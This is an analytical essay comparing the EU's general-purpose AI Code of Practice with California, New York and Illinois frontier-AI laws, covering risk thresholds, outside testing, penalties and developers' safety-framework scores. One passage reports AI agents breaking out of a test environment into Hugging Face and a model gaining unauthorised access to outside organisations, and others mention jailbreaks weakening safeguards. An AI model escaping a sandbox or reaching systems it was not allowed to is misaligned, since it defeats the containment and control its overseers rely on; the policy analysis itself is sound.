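The provider then decides how much risk is too much. Signatories must "describe and justify" in the framework "how they will determine whether the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". They must explain why their risk tiers keep each risk and the overall risk acceptable, and apply a safety margin to allow for problems such as weak testing or safeguards that users learn to get around. For example, if a provider considers the risk unacceptable once a model can guide a novice through most steps of making a pathogen,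 it should act before the model reaches that point, because its tests may have missed some of what the model can do.

A signatory may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the risks again, and where necessary hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. California's law does not require developers to judge the risks acceptable before going ahead.

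The Code sets a looser standard for safeguards against misuse than for testing. Safeguards must be "appropriate", which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The Code gives input and output filters, refusal training and access for vetted users as examples, but requires none of them. According to the chapter's opening principles, appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. Evaluations, risk modelling, attempts to draw out a model's full abilities and methods for checking whether the safeguards work must all be at least state of the art.

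These definitions could raise minimum standards a good deal. The glossary defines best practice as the methods providers accept as best for assessing and reducing systemic risk, and the state of the art as the forefront that "goes beyond best practice". If one leading firm shows that a new classifier stops far more jailbreaks, a firm that lags behind will find it harder to defend its older filter as appropriate, even if the Code isn't amended. Because the standard depends partly on what researchers and companies are doing, it would stagnate only if the whole field did.

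The Code sets a more concrete minimum for protecting a model's weights. A provider must plan for insiders and for outside attackers, whose strength the glossary sets at the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Appendices list measures such as encryption and background checks, and a provider that departs from one must achieve the same objective another way. The commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little, but it also means that the security duty ends for any model that open models overtake.

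### Outside testing and reports

The Code probably differs most from the American laws in its rule on outside testing. Before release, qualified evaluators with no financial or managerial dependence on the provider must test the model for systemic risks. The provider must give them adequate time and access, including, where appropriate, access to a version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations. Unlike Illinois's auditors, the Code's evaluators examine what the model can do, so their results could show that a provider's threshold or safeguard is too weak.

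Under one of the two exceptions, a provider need not use outside evaluators if it looked early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then count the missing evidence as extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators with good information security are scarce, so firms may well use this exception in good faith, and a regulator would find it hard to tell a half-hearted search from an honest one.

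The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference may be a model that went on sale before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or one that has since passed the full risk process, provided nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks and have no difference likely to make it materially more dangerous. The provider must also know the reference model in depth, which in most cases means having built it. A company can use this exception to release a smaller version of an old model, but could hardly use it to launch its most capable model yet.

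After launch, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable model versions, including one with minimal safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings and follow the Code's rules of conduct, and they can generally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

The AI Office learns the results through a model report, which the provider must submit by the time the model goes on the market. The report explains in detail why the provider considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It also includes all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a description of every safeguard with its limitations. The provider may redact information only on the basis of national security law. A provider acting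 in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version at once. It must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing has changed or a more capable model is less than a month away.

Under the Code, a provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure in which its model was involved, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death. The five-day deadline applies to the theft of a model's weights even if nobody has been hurt, whereas SB 53 requires a report of such a theft only if it results in death or injury.

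### What happens when a provider changes its framework

Under the Code, as in California, a provider can rewrite its framework without permission. It must record what changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. California requires developers to publish the new version within 30 days.

The bigger difference is that the new version must still be "at least state-of-the-art". California requires only a justification, but a signatory that weakened its framework would have to argue that the weaker version was still at the forefront of the field. That would be hard if its rivals had kept stronger frameworks.

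The provider must also assess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. A serious incident involving another company's similar model can be reason enough. The assessment covers whether the provider has followed the framework and whether the framework suits its models, including those it expects to build over the next year. The Code therefore requires a judgment of adequacy, which Illinois does not require of its auditors, but the company makes that judgment about its own framework.

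The table separates what the Code fixes from what a signatory decides.

| Matter | The Code fixes | The provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Four compulsory risks and a process for finding others | Which further risks are systemic |
| Risk tiers | Tiers must be measurable, describe abilities and include one not yet reached | Where each tier begins and how to measure it |
| Acceptable risk | A written justification, a safety margin and no release while the risk is unacceptable | The criteria and the size of the margin |
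| Misuse safeguards | They must withstand attempts to get around them | Which safeguards to use |
| Security of weights | The minimum strength of attacker to plan for | Alternative measures with the same effect |
| Outside testing | Compulsory before release, with two exceptions | Which qualified evaluators to use |
| Changes to the framework | A record of changes, a yearly assessment and a copy for the AI Office | The new content, if it remains state of the art |

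### Do providers still set their own standard?

Critics can make a good case from the right-hand column. The Code sets no figure for tolerable risk and no capability level at which a particular safeguard becomes mandatory. Two signatories could set their biological-weapons tiers at very different points, each with a written justification. The chapter also has no approval stage. The provider confirms its own framework, decides whether its own risks are acceptable, and then informs the AI Office.

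But the AI Office does not have to accept the provider's answer. If a signatory set a threshold so high that no foreseeable model would reach it, the state laws would probably allow it, but the AI Office could argue that the tier is not appropriate, that the justification fails to show that the risk is acceptable, or that the framework falls short of the state of the art. Since adherence to the Code does not conclusively prove compliance, the AI Office could also argue, regardless of the framework, that the provider has failed to mitigate a systemic risk as Article 55 requires.

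The European Commission can require documents and, if they prove insufficient, evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) adds that the AI Office can demand corrective steps and issue fines. In extreme cases, the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled (etailment's *EU-Kommission*, 2026), which no US state can do under the laws described above.

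Providers draft their own standard, but the AI Office makes the final decision, at least on paper. Its veto is useful only if it can win an argument about a word as open to interpretation as "acceptable". A provider would presumably reply that it had justified its criteria, that experts disagree, and that the Code deliberately left the choice to it. Without a number to cite, officials would need their own technical evidence. The chairs of the drafting groups anticipated this problem and urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200, and to pay technical specialists far more than usual government salaries.

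The European Commission can also narrow providers' discretion by interpretation. Its report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses the Code's commitment on who manages risk inside a company. It draws on the Code's text, EU law and practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a detailed checklist. The method would suit acceptance criteria just as well, and a checklist for those would limit providers' discretion much more.

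### How the Code was drafted, and who signed

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which took nine months and included several rounds of comment from companies, civil society and researchers. Three working groups covered the safety chapter, one each for risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance. By the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, the drafters were mainly simplifying the text.

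Companies complained that the drafts were too demanding, while campaigners thought they were becoming too weak. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the requirements unworkable, and Google's Kent Walker objected to outside testing of models, among other things. The third draft separated a short list of risks that every provider had to assess from a longer list that providers only had to consider. Members of the European Parliament protested that this made assessing threats to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, effectively optional. Reporters Without Borders left the process, complaining that the draft neglected the threat to reliable information.

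The final text, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025, gave each side part of what it wanted. It kept outside testing, with the exceptions described above, and left discrimination and other threats to rights on the list of examples rather than adding them to the four compulsory risks. The chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" but called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, predicted that it would make leading companies' practices safer. The chairs also wanted a regular review, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Without a regular review, the fixed parts of the Code, such as its list of four risks, could become outdated even as the "state of the art" advances.

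The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's report of October 2026. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI has since explained publicly how its safety work matches the Code. Meta announced on July 18, 2025 that it would not sign, and its executive Joel Kaplan argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI said at the end of July 2025 that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must prove compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

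Meta has ample resources, and its refusal to sign does not remove it from the AI Office's reach. Such refusals do make the Code less effective at raising minimum standards, since a company that dislikes a commitment can decline it and argue over Article 55 instead. Mistral's signature suggests the Code can still raise them. Mistral had published no framework under the Seoul commitments, and the Code now commits it to having one if any of its models carries systemic risk.

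### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

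The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq dates them to August 29. According to Mondaq, one set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. Arab48 reports that Chinese firms were among the recipients.

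These questions became more urgent over the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September a Commission spokesperson said it was high time providers got their most advanced models under control, etailment reported. The Commission was also building secure test environments to examine models itself, which would give it the technical evidence it would need in a dispute over acceptable risk.

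In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information. Bot Mutiny's blog post *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarizes a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. On November 6 the Office sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had happened, which models were responsible and which incidents took place in Europe, according to ECO's report from a briefing in Lisbon, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked an overall picture. She said requests for information were the usual first step and investigations could follow.

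Both companies signed the Code, so the episode is an early test of it, with mixed results so far. The regulator could demand answers within weeks of gaining its powers, and it did not accept what the companies had volunteered. But it also relied on newspapers for facts it should have received under the reporting rules.

Bot Mutiny notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The wording of Article 55 helps the Commission, because it extends to risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. But the duties fall on providers, and a company still testing a model is arguably not yet its provider. If a court took the narrower view, the AI Office would have much less say over what happens inside a laboratory before release.

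## How little can a developer promise and still comply?

A developer can promise very little and still comply with California's SB 53, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, a paper the group published in November 2025, argued that the law would let a big AI company say, in effect, "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks", because it thinks them unimportant. The group added that SB 53 would not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it found in a model already in use, and that a company could drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. The paper also quoted Governor Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough".

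Taken literally, the charge is probably wrong, because a page admitting that the company had no protocols would probably fall outside the statutory definition of a framework. The act, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also instructs courts to construe it liberally, which would help the Attorney General argue that an empty page doesn't comply. But a company needs only a few more sentences to be fairly safe. It could say that a committee reviews test results before each release and considers appropriate mitigations, which is a protocol, though a poor one, and then cover the rest of the ten statutory matters just as vaguely.

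Even Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), who call SB 53 a possible blueprint for other governments in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, agree that it leaves standards and methods to the company, which must then follow what it wrote. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* scored SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance and rated it "partial" on three, "vague" on five (including safety and accountability) and "absent" on two. The low marks partly reflect the kind of law California chose, because some of the criteria, such as a ban on releasing certain models, are unlikely to appear in a disclosure law. Still, the analysis is right that SB 53 makes companies publish their intentions without any check on whether they carry them out.

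Two hypothetical large frontier developers could both cover all ten matters while promising very different things. Developer A writes that it will treat a model as dangerous once the model can help people with basic scientific training make a known pathogen. From then on, it will run filters on every request, and an outside laboratory will test each new model before release. Developer B writes that it will "consider appropriate mitigations" for any serious risk.

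### Criticism, false statements and recognised standards

Defenders of SB 53 can answer that B's vagueness would damage its reputation, because anyone could compare the two frameworks and a scored comparison would place B near the bottom. With every release, B would also have to publish a transparency report stating the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and reporting no involvement would look bad next to A's work with a laboratory. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* also predicts pressure from customers, investors and acquirers as they come to treat such reports as normal.

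The law does guarantee the information this criticism relies on, as Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts, but it doesn't oblige B to respond. Customers and investors mostly care about risks to themselves, and most of the people a pathogen would kill are neither customers nor investors. Brookings itself asks whether the reports will "drift toward boilerplate". Criticism will probably influence a company that relies on its reputation for safety to recruit staff, but B, which chose its wording knowingly, may not be such a company.

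The ban on false statements does more than critics allow, because it can apply to a developer's stated reasons for doing nothing. Suppose a developer wrote that it took no action because it thought the risks unimportant, while its own tests showed a model helping novices with a pathogen. That would be a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and the developer could not plead good faith. But B said only that it would consider mitigations, so its statement is true if it holds a meeting and considers them.

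The ban could even encourage vagueness. In the comments on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an online explainer, one reader argued that it gives companies a reason to stop talking about catastrophic risk, because silence is safer than a statement that might turn out to be misleading. Another guessed that bad faith would be hard to prove in court. That worry is weaker than it sounds, because the good-faith exception protects a sincere statement only if it was also reasonable. The explainer's author replied to the first reader that companies must publish frameworks and risk summaries anyway. That answer works only if the law requires those documents to be reasonably detailed, as the author thinks it probably does. B's framework is a test of this view, and judging by the wording, he is probably wrong.

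Defenders have a stronger argument on recognised standards. The first of the ten matters is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Brookings reads this as a duty to show alignment with such standards, and reads the item on third parties as a duty to include independent assessments. If a court agreed, B's framework would probably fall short. But the statute requires only a description of the developer's approach, and B can write that it follows the development of standards and adopts those it finds relevant. Singer and Phillips-Robins also go beyond the text when they write that a framework must explain why the company believes its safeguards are adequate, since the matching item covers how the developer approaches reviewing their adequacy.

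The standards item could still become more useful over time. Once a recognised body publishes a detailed standard for, say, testing biological risk, B will have to either adopt it or publish an approach that plainly omits it. Developers with specific frameworks would help form the "industry-consensus best practices" that B must address. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal agency to set formal standards drawn from companies' own commitments and then hold companies to them, which would remove B's choice.

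### Two developers, four sets of rules

The table applies each regime to both frameworks. The EU column assumes that the developer has signed the Code and that its model carries systemic risk.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315, from 2028) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does A's framework pass? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if A adds the other three compulsory risks and meets the remaining requirements |
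| Does B's? | Probably | Doubtful | Probably | No |
| Who can act against B? | The Attorney General | The Attorney General; a state office can issue rules | The Attorney General; an auditor can record deviations | The AI Office |
| What must B change? | Probably nothing | Add detail about its process | Probably nothing | Set measurable risk tiers, justify the risk it accepts, and use robust safeguards |
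| Can A switch to B's wording? | Yes, with a published justification | Yes, with more detail than B gave | Yes, with a published justification | No |

Under SB 53, the two developers can behave identically and face different consequences. Suppose each releases a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and neither runs a filter. A has broken its framework and owes a fine. B held its meeting, considered a filter and decided against it, so it has done what it promised. The Attorney General could still sue B, arguing that its page was not a framework, but winning might change little because the penalty section provides for a fine and no order to rewrite the document.

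California's whistleblower rules would let B's staff report the danger to the Attorney General even though B had broken no rule, but SB 53 gives the Attorney General no power to stop it. The rules also protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and a developer that promises little may have few such employees.

New York's phrase "in detail" is an obstacle for B, whose three words about mitigations are hardly detailed. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, nonetheless says that New York uses "the same language" as California, so some companies may see no need to write more. The new state office could settle the point by rule, and New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also lets the office require companies to submit their frameworks.

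However, a developer can describe a weak process in detail. B could explain that the head of product receives a two-page summary a week before launch, discusses it with one engineer and decides the same day. Readers would learn something from that, and it would probably satisfy New York's law even if B ran no filters.

Illinois also requires an audit, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). B, the less careful company, could publish a cleaner audit than A. At A, the auditor has many things to check, such as whether the laboratory finished its tests before release and whether the filters ran on every request. The auditor will probably find a few lapses, and A must publish the report that lists them. At B, the auditor checks that somebody considered mitigations. B could still do badly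 if the auditor thought its page fell short of the statutory definition and recorded a material deviation, or if the detailed assessment of internal controls exposed weaknesses.

The EU Code rules out B's wording. A signatory must define measurable tiers of model capability for biological weapons and the other three compulsory risks, and may use other kinds of criteria only for risks outside that list. Its framework must also describe the safeguards needed at each tier. The phrase "appropriate mitigations" meets neither requirement. If B had refused to sign, it would have to show the AI Office another adequate way of meeting Article 55, and a promise to consider mitigations would be poor evidence.

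A's document would also need revising for Europe, since it covers only biology. But A could build on it, whereas B would have to start again.

If A decides that its filters cost too much and copies B's framework word for word, California requires it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. A remains liable for any breaches of the old framework that occurred while it was in force. The justification must not be misleading, so A could not claim that the danger had receded if its own tests showed the opposite. But it could write that its rivals run no filters and that it can no longer afford to be the exception, and if that were true, the state would have no ground for complaint. Illinois has the same rule. In New York, A would have to describe its new, weaker process in detail.

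In Europe, the rewrite would breach the commitment to keep the framework at least state of the art, and the AI Office would see the new text within days. A's next yearly assessment would also have to list and explain every departure from the framework since the previous assessment. A company determined to promise less would do better to keep its specific format and raise the threshold, so that the filters apply only to a model far more capable than any it has. It would then have to defend the new threshold and safety margin to the AI Office, which is harder than publishing a justification but easier than defending B's three words.

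### Negligence: what a court could make of the frameworks after a disaster

Defenders can also reply that ordinary negligence law still applies. The victims of an attack cannot sue a developer for breaking its framework, but each of the three state laws preserves duties and remedies under other law. Victims could therefore still sue for failure to take reasonable care, and a court would want to know what careful developers do. SB 53's operative sections create no general duty of care, although Brookings credits the law with creating one that a court could assess. The legislature only declared, in its opening findings, that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". A plaintiff's lawyer could quote that finding but could not base a claim on it.

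American courts generally treat the practice of comparable firms as evidence of reasonable care, but not as decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a gale because the tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though tugs did not yet generally carry them. A developer could therefore lose even if nobody else in the industry ran filters. The case against B would be easier if A and most of its peers did run them, because the plaintiffs could show the jury A's published framework and ask why B had no filters. B's silence protects it from a fine under SB 53, but protects it much less in a negligence suit.

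A's framework could also hurt A. If A had promised filters and failed to run them, the framework would show that A knew about the danger and thought the precaution practicable. Courts differ on how to use a company's internal rules. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), California's Supreme Court held that a jury may consider an employer's safety rules as evidence of what due care requires. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), Indiana's Supreme Court overturned a shopper's award because the trial judge had let the jury treat the store's rules as evidence of ordinary care. The court wanted companies to be free to follow best practices without turning them into a legal standard. The same concern applies to A, which could avoid the risk by writing as little as B.

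Negligence law therefore gives B a reason to adopt what its peers do and A a reason to write down less of what it does. B's incentive is probably the weaker one, because a plaintiff would have to show that a filter would have stopped this particular attacker, who might have found the information elsewhere or used another model. The developer would also blame the attacker, and New York's amended act expressly leaves it free to do so. Any payment would come after the deaths, and a company with $500 million in revenue could not pay for a disaster costing several billion.

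Some proposals would make a developer's own promises matter less in court. Ramakrishnan, in an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, suggests that when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to a crime, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people may legitimately expect, the case should reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes a Rhode Island bill, S0358, that would go further. It could hold a developer liable for injuries to people who never used its model, even if the developer had taken considerable care. Under either approach, a developer would lose less by publishing specific promises, since a victim could win without relying on them.

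### What a specific promise costs

How hard do the penalties push A towards B's wording? The figures that follow are illustrative and rest on guesses, as there is no enforcement record to draw on. Take a developer with $500 million in revenue and 20 specific commitments. Suppose that in any year it has a 5 per cent chance of breaching each commitment, that the Attorney General has a 20 per cent chance of detecting a breach, and that each detected breach costs the full $1 million:

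20 × 0.05 × 0.20 × $1 million = $0.2 million

That is 0.04 per cent of revenue, or $10,000 for each commitment. Since the fine depends on severity, the average would probably be lower. But it could be much higher, because SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation. If a court counted each day without a promised filter as a separate violation, the maximum for a year would be $365 million.

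*AI at the Frontier* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Data Privacy and Security Insider, calls $1 million per violation a high ceiling that is likely to encourage compliance and documentation. That seems right for documentation, because publishing a page costs far less than $1 million. But a company that deliberately abandons a promised filter faces, on the same assumptions, a 20 per cent chance of a $1 million fine, or an expected fine of $0.2 million. If the filter costs more than that to run, the fine alone does not give the company enough financial reason to keep it. The table repeats this calculation for other maximum penalties, counting one violation each time.

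| Penalty | Maximum | Expected fine at a 20% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| California, or a first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | $0.2 million |
| A later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | $0.6 million |
| A first violation under the RAISE Act before its amendment | $10 million | $2 million |
| EU AI Act, for a company with $2 billion in turnover | $60 million | $12 million |

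The EU's maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover, and to impose a fine the Commission would have to show a breach of the AI Act, since departing from a framework is not automatically an infringement. Even so, the EU maximum could plausibly exceed the cost of a safeguard, while the American maximums mostly could not. These calculations may understate how easy it is to detect a missing filter, because any user can try a forbidden request and tell a journalist. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice a skipped internal test.

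For an expensive safeguard, then, the cost of running it matters far more than liability. If A's filters cost $5 million a year, switching them off saves 500 times as much as the $10,000 in expected fines that A avoids by softening its promise to run them. A developer that softens its wording but keeps its filters may well be acting on legal advice. One that also drops the filters is almost certainly doing so to save the $5 million, and would have wanted to without any law.

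Liability has more influence over promises that are inexpensive to keep but easy to miss, such as deadlines. Anthropic missed a three-month testing deadline by three days in 2024, before any of these penalties existed. If a company has a 50 per cent chance of such a slip and an auditor has an 80 per cent chance of noticing it, the expected fine in Illinois is $0.4 million, or $1.2 million for a repeat. The company could avoid nearly all of that expected fine, at no expense, by replacing "every three months" with "regularly". The public would lose a commitment it could check, though the company might still test just as often.

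Audits strengthen this incentive. If an auditor raised the chance of detection from 20 to 80 per cent across all 20 commitments, A's expected cost would rise from $0.2 million to $0.8 million, while B's would stay close to zero. As long as the state has no standard for what a framework must promise, better checking will make A's promises more credible but also make B's wording more attractive. These costs are still small compared with $500 million in revenue, so a company that gains customers or recruits from its reputation for safety would probably keep A's wording.

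Fear of a lawsuit could discourage specific promises more than the fines do. If A's lawyers believed that a specific promise added a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing a $1 billion negligence case, they would put its expected cost at $100,000 a year, ten times the figure for fines. Nobody can estimate such a probability with confidence, and cautious lawyers may advise against writing anything that a jury could read as an admission.

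In the EU, a signatory gains nothing by being vague, because a framework without measurable tiers already breaches the Code and invites scrutiny from the AI Office. To reduce its exposure, a company has to make specific promises that are easier to keep, such as using a filter only at a higher level of danger.

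## How have frameworks and misuse safeguards changed since the laws?

Frameworks should have become looser since 2025 if fear of penalties makes firms write vaguely, and the weakest should have moved towards the strongest if the laws are raising standards. Testing either prediction requires a measurement from before the laws took effect. The most detailed is a study by Stelling and colleagues, done at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI developers' risk management. It scored the frameworks of twelve developers, mostly as they stood in 2025.

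### The baseline

Stelling and colleagues checked each framework against 65 criteria, such as whether the developer states the maximum risk it will accept. A framework scores 0 on a criterion it never mentions, 25 or 50 per cent for a partial treatment, and 75 per cent or more for a thorough one. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Each of the four parts of a framework counts for a quarter of the total.

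Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, was third with 24. Eight of the twelve scored 20 per cent or less, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8. The table compares the median firm with a hypothetical one that used the best practice among its peers on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median firm | Firm with every peer's best practice | Gap in percentage points |
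|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis | 17% | 39% | 22 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Overall | 18% | 54% | 36 |

The 36-point gap roughly measures how much a law could require without going beyond what some company has already promised. G42 already promises a yearly outside audit of its compliance. The South Korean company Naver promises to test its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold, while seven of the twelve firms commit to no regular schedule. Amazon describes its security measures over nearly three pages, while xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Legislators could copy any of the stronger promises into law, but so far only Illinois has done something similar, with yearly audits from 2028.

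There is less good practice to copy on misuse safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared the top score of 40 per cent on misuse, and the other firms scored between 10 and 30 per cent. No firm had set a measurable standard for its filters, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreak attempts. So even a law requiring every developer to match the best would not specify how strong a filter has to be.

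The scores rate only documents. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released its model Grok 4 without a model card. A developer also gets credit for having a capability threshold, however high it sets the threshold. And because governance counts for as much as safeguards, a firm could climb a long way without protecting anyone. xAI scored 22, 21, 5 and 16 per cent on the four parts, which averages 16. If it copied its peers' best governance practices and changed nothing else, its total would be:

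(22 + 21 + 5 + 75) ÷ 4 ≈ 31 per cent

That is close to Anthropic's score, with no new filter.

The ranking in the middle of the table is also uncertain. Stelling and colleagues place Meta one point above Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a rating project that looks at more than frameworks, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The top two firms are far enough ahead of most of the others that these doubts probably don't affect their lead.

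### Which developers have published or strengthened a framework?

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect. One of the index's six domains covers safety frameworks, divided into the same four parts that SaferAI used.

| Developer | 2025 framework, as scored by Stelling and colleagues | Grade for frameworks, summer 2026 | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 |
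|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | D | F |
| Z.ai | None published | D- | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | None published | D- | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | None published | F | D | F |
| Mistral | None published | F | Not graded | F |

Of the eight firms with two overall grades, only Meta improved and four declined. These grades are a poor guide to the laws' effects because they also cover matters such as user privacy, and since the winter edition the institute has added indicators for military use and the handling of serious incidents. Some firms may also have received lower grades for not answering the institute's survey. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* lists xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral as the firms that did not answer.

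The grades for frameworks are more relevant, and the leaders in 2025 still lead. Other companies may have caught up somewhat, but this is hard to tell because the two sets of scores come from different judges using different scales. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but its reviewers complained that the documents sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-makers.

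The subjects that firms added are the best evidence that the laws had an effect. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and the use of models inside the company. Manipulation is one of the Code of Practice's four compulsory risks, and Google signed the Code. The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk omits manipulation, so if a law prompted that addition, it was the European one. Internal use is one of the ten matters that SB 53 requires a framework to address. Google DeepMind might have added these subjects anyway as its research progressed, but its new chapters match the legal lists so closely that this would be quite a coincidence.

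Meta is the closest example of a lagging developer whose framework improved because of a law. The reviewers credited it with more detail on how it identifies risks and models threats, and with provisions on loss of control, which the state laws' definition also covers. Because Meta refused to sign the Code, SB 53 is the likelier legal cause, although the duties in Article 55 apply to Meta regardless. But Meta had published a framework before either law bound it, and its release of new models in 2026 could have prompted a rewrite on its own. The improvement is also small. Meta's framework earned a C-, and the reviewers still want measurable thresholds and a way to audit them.

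xAI's case looks more like paperwork. It published a fuller framework, yet the reviewers found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. A company can meet most of SB 53's duties in that condition.

The index does not cover Microsoft or Amazon, both of which scored 18 per cent in SaferAI's study, so it cannot show whether the middle of the industry has changed.

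None of the four companies without a published framework in 2025 had published one by June 2026. Mistral may still have given European officials a framework that the index's reviewers haven't seen, because the Code's signatories send their full frameworks to the AI Office and need not make them public. Its F therefore measures only what outsiders can see.

The five companies that updated their frameworks had all published one voluntarily, under the Seoul commitments or earlier. The strongest evidence that the laws raised minimum standards would be a firm that had no framework until a law required one, and the index contains no such firm.

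### What protects the models released in 2026?

The year's strictest protection came in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of cybersecurity partners and said it did not plan a general release. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, give the company's reason: the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, and wide access would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. The model had already found thousands of such flaws, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some runs that produced working exploits cost less than $50.

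No state law required this, and the new ability is a sufficient explanation for the decision.

The federal government then imposed restrictions of its own. In June, days after Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to order its suspension. The government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic on June 30, NDTV reports. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI similarly limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at first, at the government's request, so that officials could assess it. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. These interventions were unrelated to the developers' frameworks and restricted access more tightly than the state laws could.

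Most models do reach the public, and protection against biological and chemical misuse then depends mainly on filters and on training the model to refuse. The index's reviewers counted Anthropic's classifiers among the industry's few constructive efforts against the most serious risks, though they judged those efforts inadequate overall. But in independent tests, Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

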